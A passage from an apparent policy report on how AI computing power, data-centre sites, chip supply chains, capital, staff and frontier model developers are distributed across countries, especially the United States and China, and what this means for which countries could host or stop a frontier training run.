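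The Chinese shares vary more, from 15% to 10% and then to about 5% in the 2030 projection. Part of the reason is that megawatts measure how much electricity a site can use, and the amount of computing this provides depends on the chips. Colossus 2, a data centre that the American company SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, according to Epoch AI's latest figures. Horinger has about 480. Zhangbei has only about 190, according to a copy of Epoch AI's data published by Globaia (2026), because it uses the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules.

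Measuring in megawatts should therefore make China look two to six times larger, relative to the United States, than measuring in operations. But the study that used gigawatts found the lowest Chinese share. The studies' different dates may explain some of this, but the low share also suggests that Xie and colleagues missed a lot of Chinese capacity, even though three of the four work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

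The estimates also cover different periods. Pilz and colleagues measured the stock of machines in early 2025, while the customs estimate adds up everything delivered since 2022. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the past twelve months. A country's share would therefore fall by more than half if it kept all its chips but bought none for a year.

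This could account for the whole drop in China's share from 15% to 10%. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year between spring 2025 and autumn 2026, China's share would have fallen that far if it received about 8% of the new computing power. That is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes a pause in Nvidia's official exports to China after the United States tightened its controls. As a result, Huawei became China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed, which may not match their performance in practice.

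China's share may well keep falling unless its imports grow. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

Chinese secrecy makes all of these numbers less certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, and they left China out of their chart of plans to 2030 because they had too little information. Even so, recent corrections have lowered some Chinese figures. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger fell from 117,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026 to 81,000 by November. That month, Epoch AI also cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000, mostly because it had revised its assumptions about which chips were inside. Its estimate of Wuhu's power use hardly changed.

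### How many countries could host a frontier run

A country doesn't need a large share of the world's computing power to host a frontier training run. The chips behind GPT-6 Astra come to roughly 200,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. The world had about 20.2 million at the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. So 1% to 1.5% of the total would have been enough, if those chips were all in one place and available for the run.

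The broadest measure is the number of countries with any AI chips. A University of Oxford census of cloud regions, the locations where cloud companies rent out computing power, found AI chips in 33 countries. Of these, 24 had chips powerful enough for training, and the other nine had only chips better suited to running finished models.

This census helps rule countries out, since one with no suitable chips for rent is unlikely to be close to the frontier. It can miss countries whose chips are all in private data centres, but its bigger limitation is that it records whether a country has chips, not how many. A region with a few hundred training-grade chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand, though a few hundred would take decades to train a model like Astra. The 24 countries therefore include many that could train small models but not frontier ones.

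To measure single sites, Epoch AI looks for data centres in satellite images. Its *Methodology* explains that cooling equipment is one of the main features that distinguish them from warehouses, because AI chips produce so much heat that the equipment has to extend outside the building. If analysts know the number and type of chips, they calculate the site's power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise, they infer the site's power from the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable, and then estimate which chips are likely to be inside.

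The table lists some large operating sites outside the United States, with Colossus 2 for comparison. All figures are from Epoch AI. IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling.

| Site | Host | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 584,000 | 473 |
| Google Waltham Cross | United Kingdom | 124,000 | 88 |
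| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 84,000 | 72 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 81,000 | 170 |
| Huawei Wuhu | China | 53,000 | 197 |
| CoreWeave Norway | Norway | 51,000 | 42 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | China | 48,000 | 118 |
| Southgate Melbourne | Australia | 46,000 | 41 |

How many of these countries qualify depends on how long a developer is willing to wait for a training run to finish. The next table starts with the Oxford counts and applies increasingly strict thresholds. Most of the numbers below the Oxford counts are minimums, because Epoch AI's database covered only about 26% of world capacity in March 2026. The training times are based on the earlier estimate of 146 days on 100,000 H100s.

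| Requirement | Time for a run of Astra's size | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI chips in a cloud region | not applicable | 33 |
| Training-grade chips in a cloud region | not applicable | 24 |
| One site with 40,000 H100-equivalents | 12 months | At least 7 (United States, Malaysia, United Kingdom, Indonesia, China, Norway, Australia) |
| One site with 80,000 | 6 months | At least 5 (the above without Norway and Australia) |
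| One site with 100,000 | 5 months | At least 3 (United States, Malaysia, United Kingdom) |
| One site with 200,000 | 10 weeks | At least 2 (United States, Malaysia) |
| One site with 1,000,000 | 2 weeks | 1 (United States) |

A year is probably too long, because newer chips and better methods would overtake the run before it finished. Five months is slow but plausible, given that Stanford HAI found leading models training for more than 100 days. So two or three countries are known to have a big enough site, while 24 have suitable chips. The Gulf states would join the two or three if their planned campuses are built.

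The number in the middle rows is approximate. Epoch AI's power estimates can normally be off by a factor of 1.4, which could put Horinger above 100,000 H100-equivalents or Waltham Cross below that level. Uncertainty about the chips adds to the possible error.

Malaysia's place is safer, although the estimate for Nusajaya also involves some guesswork. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* gives the site 282,000 H100-equivalents from January 2026, based on four new buildings that looked complete and on the operator's statements about capacity in the region. Another 302,000 are in four buildings that still had some construction work around them in April, and Epoch AI assumed these would take six months to finish and bring up to full capacity. Even without those four buildings, the site would pass 200,000.

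There seems to be no public information on who owns the chips at Nusajaya. If several tenants share the site, it may be that none has enough for a frontier run. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre when they have the same hardware owner or facility operator, and it notes that they may not be networked together. The same caution applies in the United States, where SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor all use one site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The table therefore shows which countries have enough hardware in one place, but some of that hardware may not be available for a single job.

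### Horinger and the gap between first and second

China has the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power but comes below Malaysia, Britain and Indonesia in a ranking of single sites. Horinger, which Epoch AI uses to illustrate China's computing gap, helps explain why.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the building-by-building construction of a site in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. In March 2026 analysts did not count Building 4 as running at full capacity, because they could see no water vapour above its cooling towers and a crane was still over it. In May the images showed cars parked in front and coloured streaks on some of the fans, a sign that they were turning, so the analysts added the building to the total. They also reduced the site's estimated capacity by about a quarter, because local reports put rack occupancy in the district at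 76%.

Horinger had 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, when Epoch AI compared the two in early November. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 from 1,112,000 to 1,475,000, which reduces Horinger's capacity to 5.5% of Colossus 2's. One expansion in Memphis added more than four times Horinger's capacity, which shows how quickly such comparisons go out of date.

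Dates also show the gap. Epoch AI's record of the world's largest site begins in August 2024, when the largest was a Google data centre in Nebraska with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size in August 2026, two years behind. It should have about 141,000 by early 2028. The world's largest site passed that level no later than February 2025, when Colossus 1 reached 200,000, so Horinger will be at least three years behind in early 2028.

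On paper, Horinger could do the arithmetic needed to train a model like Astra in about six months. If the run needed 16-bit numbers, which Horinger's Huawei chips generally process at about half the speed, it would take nearly a year. Both figures assume that the chips would achieve 40% of their rated speed on a job of that size, which is by no means certain. The frontier would probably have advanced by the time the run finished.

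DeepSeek's planned data centre at Ulanqab may not do much to close the gap. It is to have at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode (2026). Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each of these chips is worth only about half an H100, so the order would come to roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as Horinger has today, even though it sounds like more than OpenAI used for Astra. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to serve customers and currently has no plans to train on them. The site could eventually hold more chips, and DeepSeek could decide to train on them, but the size of a Chinese data centre alone is not evidence of frontier training.

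China as a whole has plenty of computing power for a frontier run. Epoch AI estimates that the country had 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of its total. This implies a total of around two million, seven to ten times what Astra used. But China is short of very large single sites, which matters a lot if a run has to take place on one campus.

### Training across several sites

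A training run can be split across several campuses. In one common arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the sites regularly combine their parameter changes. The connections between sites have to be fast enough that the chips don't spend too much time waiting. Pilz and colleagues expect developers to split runs across sites more often because of power constraints. If past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer would need nine gigawatts by 2030, more than any existing industrial facility uses.

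American developers may need several sites sooner than that. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. No data centre is that large today, and Colossus 2 should have about 1.8 million in early 2027. The projection may be too high, since Astra used about a tenth as many in 2026. If it's right, though, a test based on single sites would soon exclude every country, including the United States.

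For the current frontier, letting a country combine several sites mainly affects China. Horinger, Wuhu, Zhangbei and the Envision Galaxy site at Ulanqab together have about 214,000 H100-equivalents, just enough to pass the 200,000 mark. Combining them would be awkward because they belong to different companies and use a mix of Huawei and Nvidia chips. But these four sites hold only about a tenth of China's total computing power, so a determined government would have other options. China therefore belongs on a list of possible hosts, even though it has no site the size of Nusajaya.

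It's harder to say how many other countries would qualify. If the customs shares are right, countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the world's AI computing power, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents on the March 2026 total. That is enough for at most 18 countries with 200,000 each, and the real number must be lower because the chips are not spread evenly. A country's total also overstates what it could put into one run, because in most of these countries a developer would have to gather chips from several owners who are already using them for something else.

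Sites in neighbouring countries, such as Nusajaya and Batam on opposite sides of Singapore, could also work together on a training run. Either host country could veto the run, so the pair shouldn't count as two separate links.

The number of possible hosts over the next few years depends on whether the largest runs grow faster than the world's supply of chips. Suppose the supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and developers don't make their runs longer. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, as they have since 2020, the share of world computing power that one run needs would double every year. In three years it would be 8% to 12%, which would exclude every country except the United States and possibly China. If the largest runs only double each year, as they roughly did between Grok 4 and Astra, the share would fall to well under 1%, and more countries could host one.

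## Studies of who controls the data centres, chips, capital and staff

A count by territory assigns every machine to the country where it is located, but those machines are often run by a foreign company whose home government can give it orders. If the US government can halt a training run in Norway by instructing a company in Seattle, Norway's government isn't the only one that decides whether the run goes ahead.

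### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, collected public information on 775 finished and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries, which account for $360 billion of investment. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries and checked by hand everything they took from the pages it found. Where it gave no clear answer, they used ordinary searches and trade databases. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the facility or sold cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

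| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside the US and China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

On these figures, the average American-run project is worth about four times the average of all the others. In 26 countries, American companies were the only operators with recorded investment, and in eight others, only Chinese companies were. The Chinese companies worked mostly in Africa and South Asia.

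The unidentified AI projects in the bottom row are the biggest weakness. American companies' share of AI value is 56% if they run none of these projects and 81% if they run all of them. Leaving the projects out gives about 75%, which is probably too high because American companies probably run a smaller share of them than of the rest. The researchers began with a list of 22 well-known American and Chinese companies and only four from elsewhere, and a press report is more likely to mention Microsoft than a local firm.

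Investment is also only a rough measure of computing power. Land and labour cost more in some countries than in others, bulk buyers get discounts, and a billion dollars spent on an ordinary data centre buys very little AI hardware. Some projects may never be built, since 12% had already reported a delay, a cancellation or another serious setback. Public information on China is especially limited.

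The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024. If the computing power of chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since then, as Epoch AI estimates, more than four-fifths of today's AI computing power reached customers after that quarter. The researchers' list of planned projects covers some of that growth but misses anything companies announced later.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the rest, the American government may have a legal claim over 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or 76% of the total. Using the 56% share for AI projects instead gives 80%.

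The 54% isn't specific to AI, so we can repeat the calculation with customs data, which show 72% of AI computing power in the United States and 10% in China. If American companies run none of the Chinese part and 56% of the remaining 18%, American reach is 82%, or 87% if every unidentified operator is also American. Most of this comes from machines on American soil, so the weaknesses of the operator data don't change the total much, though they matter a lot for any one host.

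### What a government can order a company to do abroad

A jurisdictional hook is a legal basis for a state to regulate something outside its territory. International law recognises several grounds for jurisdiction, two of which matter most for data centres. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows it to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are.

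If an American company runs a data centre in Norway, the United States can require the company to keep records of large training runs, report them, turn away certain customers or shut a run down. It can enforce these rules at home by fining the parent company, prosecuting its managers or withdrawing its licences, but it can't send inspectors or police into the Norwegian data centre without Norway's consent.

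Norway can do that, and it can also cut off the electricity or forbid the company to carry out the American order. The company then has to choose which government to disobey. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim over a data centre is not the same as control, which depends on each state's power to enforce its rules, the company's cooperation and any agreement between the governments.

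A home government's power over its companies' foreign sites is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Companies often run these sites through a local subsidiary, which is legally a national of the host country, so the home government has to act through the parent. The home government also needs a domestic law that covers the conduct. The best-known American example, the CLOUD Act, covers access to data that American companies store abroad, and China has comparable laws, but a power to demand data doesn't let a government stop a training run. Export law offers another route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule from November 2026 that applies to some data centres anywhere in the world, depending on where their customers have their headquarters.

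The United States might be able to use its control over an American-operated data centre abroad only once. The operator can lock a customer out remotely within minutes, but the building and chips stay in the host country. A host that resented the order could seize the site and hand it to a local company. Whether that company could run frontier training would depend on its staff, spare parts and access to the software. A country without the means to run frontier training itself can block a training run at an American-operated site but can't make one happen, so it isn't yet an independent link.

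Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa that had no identifiable American or Chinese operator. American influence over those sites comes mainly from the chips. Every AI project in the dataset that disclosed its processors used American designs.

### Five owners under one government

Ownership of the chips is more concentrated than operation of the buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI attributes almost 4 million of those to chips that Google designs itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Including those would raise their share to around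 9%, on Epoch AI's median estimate.

These shares are weak evidence of who trains which models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in it. Google divides its chips among its own laboratory, products such as search and advertising, and outside customers. The data also don't record where the chips are, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, which is counted under the owner's name.

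Concentrated ownership makes regulation easier, because a rule addressed to five companies in one country would cover most of the world's AI hardware. The rule would bind those companies only as owners, so it would affect developers who rent from them through their contracts. Although the five companies are rivals, they answer to the same government, so they count as one link when links are counted by country.

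### The chip supply chain

Before any of these companies can install a chip, several others have to make it, and each stage has very few suppliers.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Export controls keep these machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect a Chinese equivalent before 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore uses an older kind of machine and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

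ITIF (2025) reports that Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity to make the most complex logic chips, the kind that do the calculations. The American share was zero in 2022. TSMC plans six factories in Arizona, but the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that only one was operating in early 2026.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading American AI chips by the end of 2025. The four main American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) bought nearly all of the world's supply of this memory in the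 second half of that year.

| Stage | Main suppliers | What a refusal would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | New leading-edge factories, after some years |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | New chips, within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | New chips, unless the designer accepts slower memory |
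| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (United States) | New or larger data centres |
| Operation | Mostly American cloud companies | Runs on machines that already exist |

Replacing Taiwan for AI alone would be easier than its 92% share suggests. The four American designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, while phones, computers and network equipment took most of the rest. A government that put AI first could maintain the supply of AI processors with a fairly small number of factories elsewhere. Packaging would be harder to replace, because the same four companies take 80–85% of TSMC's output of the type that AI chips need. Memory would also be harder, because it is in a shortage that Epoch AI expects to last through 2027.

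China has leverage over this supply chain too. It holds about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from there, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. Even a small share of purchases matters, because a factory can't skip a step when a material is missing. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that China has already used this leverage by cutting off rare earths and magnets to the United States, and that the American commerce secretary described renewed sales of Nvidia chips to China as a concession made to get them back.

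### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Huawei is the main test of whether a country can do without these suppliers. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output would provide the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia's.

Most models of a race depend on that ratio, but whether China can host a frontier run depends more on the absolute number. GPT-6 Astra used chips equivalent to 200,000 to 300,000 H100s, so one year of Huawei's output could in principle equip three or four clusters of that size.

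This output is less impressive because most of the chips use slower or foreign memory. Half of the 1.5 million chips are a slower-memory model that Huawei designed for the first stage of answering a prompt. Without them, the year's output falls to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about two clusters. Another 430,000 chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and 80,000 more on newly smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and those are worth perhaps 120,000 H100-equivalents, around half of what Astra needed.

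Rated speed also leaves out software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could improve as more Chinese laboratories use it and report problems, much as Nvidia's did, but it is still years behind.

Whether China can train frontier models on domestic chips in 2028 depends on how fast the largest training runs grow. By then, Chinese-made memory could support Huawei's production of about a million H100-equivalents a year. If the largest runs double in size every year, a frontier run in 2028 would take 0.8 to 1.2 million, close to a full year of that production. If they grow fivefold a year, it would take at least 5 million, and China would have to rely on imports, smuggling or rented machines abroad to avoid falling well behind.

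### Capital and staff

King's College London's *Will China win the AI race* puts American private investment in AI at about 12 times China's. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Private investment understates what China can spend, because the state pays for much of the work. King's College London describes a new national venture fund of about $138 billion, and provincial governments and state companies run others. At Epoch AI's price of $29 billion a gigawatt, the national fund alone could pay for nearly five gigawatts of data centres. But it also has to cover chipmaking, quantum computing and other fields, and it can't buy Nvidia chips barred from sale to China.

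Even buyers with no such restriction can't get chips quickly by spending more. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the Dutch machines to go in them, which is good evidence that memory supply, rather than finance, is limiting them.

Capital is also a weak means of control. Outside investors own parts of some large American data centres through separate companies, and some of the industry's funding comes from the Gulf. An investor can refuse to fund the next site, but it has no right to inspect or stop a training run unless its contract grants one. Investors' nationality is therefore a poor guide to which government makes the safety decisions.

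The best-known figures on staff are several years old and come from the American think tank MacroPolo, which studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022, 42% of them worked in the United States and 28% in China, compared with 59% and 11% in 2019. Of the 2022 group, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States.

Conference papers are an imperfect measure of the ability to train a frontier model. Much of the work of training one is engineering that companies don't publish, and DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips suggests that even good engineers can't always make up for unfamiliar hardware. Still, given these figures, a shortage of researchers seems unlikely to keep China from the frontier. It might keep most other countries from it, since the two leading countries employed 70% of these researchers.

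Staff are harder to control than chips because they can resign and move. Under the nationality principle, a government can forbid its citizens to help a foreign project, as the United States has done since 2022 for advanced Chinese chip factories. But staff keep their knowledge when they leave, and many researchers in American laboratories are citizens of other countries.

### Countries that can stop a run but not start one

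The Netherlands can prevent other countries from making advanced chips, which gives it some power over frontier training. But it has no site large enough for a frontier run and no developer close to attempting one, so its own chance of causing a disaster (pᵢ in the formula for world risk) is close to zero. It can still affect world risk by changing other countries' pᵢ.

In the earlier example, two careful hosts at 2% and a careless one at 10% together put the world's risk at 13.6%. If a supplier refuses to equip the careless host, and the refusal works, the risk falls to 4%. If the supplier later sells to everyone, the risk returns to 13.6% but goes no higher, because a careless supplier removes a protection without adding a danger of its own.

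The Netherlands and Taiwan therefore don't belong on the list of weak points. South Korea is harder to classify because it makes most of the memory and could also become a host if its planned three-gigawatt data centre goes ahead.

The United States is a supplier, operator, developer and host. It can restrain almost any newcomer, but it has an interest in using that power against rivals while letting its own companies continue. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory restrain it by withholding chipmaking machines, chips and memory. They are unlikely to try, because all three rely on American military protection and the hardware already in American data centres would keep working whatever they decided.

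### How long the leverage lasts

Export controls give the buyer a reason to make the restricted goods itself, and can also give it time to stockpile them. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million of them in that month. The stockpile was enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026, so the controls would take about two years to have their full effect on Huawei.

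Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how much leverage there might be by 2030. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict limits on chip sales, smuggling and remote access.

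| American lead in 2030 | Weak growth in Chinese chip production | Strong growth |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised access to American chips | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls more than triple the US lead if Chinese production grows slowly, but only raise it from threefold to fivefold if production grows fast. The value of US leverage therefore depends heavily on the growth of Chinese production, which the United States can only partly influence. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely policy is an inconsistent mix of strict and loose controls.

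Even a 17-fold American lead in computing power might not keep China from the frontier. Astra was trained on chips that made up only about 1.4% to 2.1% of the computing power in the United States. A country with a seventeenth of the American total could match that run with a quarter to a third of its chips, if it could gather them and make them work together. This would be expensive, but a government could order it if it considered the run vital. The lead would be decisive only if the largest runs used a much bigger share of American computing power.

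Optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production lead to much higher estimates of Huawei's output. If China reached two million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and used 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would still be far less than Nvidia's output, but it would be comparable to all the AI computing power now installed in the United States.

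Countries without a chip industry are much further from having a substitute. A country that lost access to Nvidia would have to turn mainly to Huawei, which can't yet meet demand in China. How long this lasts may depend on whether the suppliers keep cooperating. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States needs a coalition to match China's scale, because China combines a protected home market with vast production capacity. If Dutch or South Korean companies started selling freely to China, the United States would lose much of its leverage.

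### A Taiwan shock

A war or blockade could cut off chip supplies without anyone deciding to withhold them. Epoch AI uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the chip supply. The OECD paper *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* also uses such tables to map dependence.

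The tables make it possible to count chips that reach a product indirectly. A carmaker might spend 2% of its budget on chips and 10% on electronic parts, with chips making up a fifth of the cost of those parts. Its direct dependence on chips is then 2%, and the parts add another 2%, for a total of 4%. Repeating this calculation for every supplier, and for their suppliers in turn, gives the exposure of a whole economy. A country that assembles a large share of the world's electronics, as China does, will tend to have high exposure.

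This result gives China a reason to avoid a conflict over Taiwan, as does the likely economic damage. A Bloomberg Economics report in Insurance Journal (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China would cost about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output, in its first year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use American dependence on Taiwan to persuade American business and Beijing that the island's stability matters.

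But an economy's exposure is different from its ability to train a frontier model. Input-output tables give little weight to AI laboratories, which are a tiny part of either economy, and they measure what a country buys in a year rather than the machines it already has. Applying the customs shares to the March 2026 total gives the United States about 14.5 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million, enough for both to keep training at today's scale after a Taiwan shock. The shock would immediately keep out new hosts, since countries still waiting for their first large delivery could not train at that scale.

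The gap between the two leaders could instead narrow, because American companies would lose most of their supply of new chips, while Huawei, which now gets most of its processors from SMIC, could go on producing. At a million H100-equivalents a year, China would need about 12 years to match the current American stock, even if none of the chips wore out. At Epoch AI's optimistic rate for 2030, it would need about one year.

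## Records of who has trained frontier models and how soon others follow

Ranking countries by their AI developers gives quite a different list from ranking them by hardware, although the United States comes first on both. Malaysia has one of the few sites outside the United States large enough for a frontier training run, but Stanford HAI lists no notable model from a Malaysian developer in 2025. At least five Chinese developers are within about a year of the frontier, even though China has no single site that large.

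### Countries with developers near the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, American developers made every model at the frontier of this index from 2023 to the end of 2025. The table sorts developers by how long they took to match the best American score on the index, or on other tests where the index has no score.

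| Position | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or very near the frontier | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI) | none | none |
| Within about a year | Amazon | Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi | Mistral (France) |
| Further behind, or no comparable score | various | various | LG AI Research (South Korea), Cohere (Canada), developers in the UAE |

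In the first half of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a model within a point of the top score in Epoch AI's data, and Meta's Muse Spark was less than two months behind. The evidence for xAI dates from July 2025, when its Grok 4 was about level with the best models. Amazon is in the second row because its Ergo model took 177 days to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

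Several Chinese companies are close behind the American frontier. In April 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai released models that scored about as well as the best American models had five months earlier. The phone maker Xiaomi tied with Moonshot that month for the best open-weight model in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). After testing a Moonshot model in November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) had already noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at China's own frontier.

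Mistral's position is much less certain. Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, about eight months after American models had passed that level, but the score's error range allows for a lag of five months to a year or more. South Korea had five notable models in 2025, four of them from LG, but a model can be notable for reasons other than capability. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) also names developers in Canada and the UAE among those to watch, but doesn't show how far behind they are.

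Britain could be in the top row of the table or missing from it, depending on how one classifies Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. Epoch AI's table of models to the end of 2025 lists the company under both countries, while its 2026 table lists it under the United States alone. Both governments have some legal authority over the company, so its classification doesn't affect who could stop it.

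One country has developers at the frontier, three have developers within about a year of it, and a few more have developers further behind. Training compute is even more concentrated. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The total leaves out models with no compute estimate, including many of the largest American ones, so the true American share is probably higher.

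### Companies or countries as links

Companies train these models, so accident risk should be counted by company rather than by country. If each of five American developers independently had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one did so would be 9.6%, the same as if each developer were in a different country. Treating the United States as a single link with one company's risk would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of almost five. The least careful of the five may also be much worse than the average.

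The case for counting countries is that a government can bind all of its developers at once. If one national rule halved the risk at each of the five companies, the total risk would fall from 9.6% to 4.9%. If the companies were in five different countries, five governments would have to pass the rule to get the same result, and any of them could refuse or cheat. A company also can't opt out of its country's law the way a country can stay out of a treaty, though it can try to move abroad.

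Governments do sometimes use this power. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). This is good evidence that Washington can override a frontier developer at short notice, but weaker evidence about training, because officials can see a product on the market far more easily than a training run inside a data centre, and they had to deal with only one company rather than five.

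A government with the power to bind developers may also not use it well. If officials relax a rule because they fear falling behind, every developer in the country may become less careful at once. It seems best to count countries when asking how many parties an agreement needs, and developers when estimating the risk without one. An agreement between the United States and China would cover at least eleven developers at or within a year of the frontier, and Mistral would be the main one outside it.

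### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. To measure the gap on a given day, it finds the last time the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

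Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones in the first months of 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones don't, so comparing open models with closed ones covers mostly the same models as comparing Chinese models with American ones.

The four-month figure may be too low. It corresponds to an average gap of eight points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a rise of eight points takes about seven months. The two estimates probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. The best American score had jumped from about 150 to 153 in November 2025, which puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind. If the frontier had risen steadily from GPT-5's score, it would have reached 151.6 in September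 2025, seven months before Kimi K2.6.

The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind the frontier, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish imply about two. The model scored within three or four points of GPT-5.5 on two university mathematics contests and an olympiad qualifier. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of porting software between programming languages, and 46% to 79% on abstract puzzles that are mostly not public. Developers can't easily train towards questions they haven't seen, so the private tests are the better guide. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it fixed its list of tests in advance.

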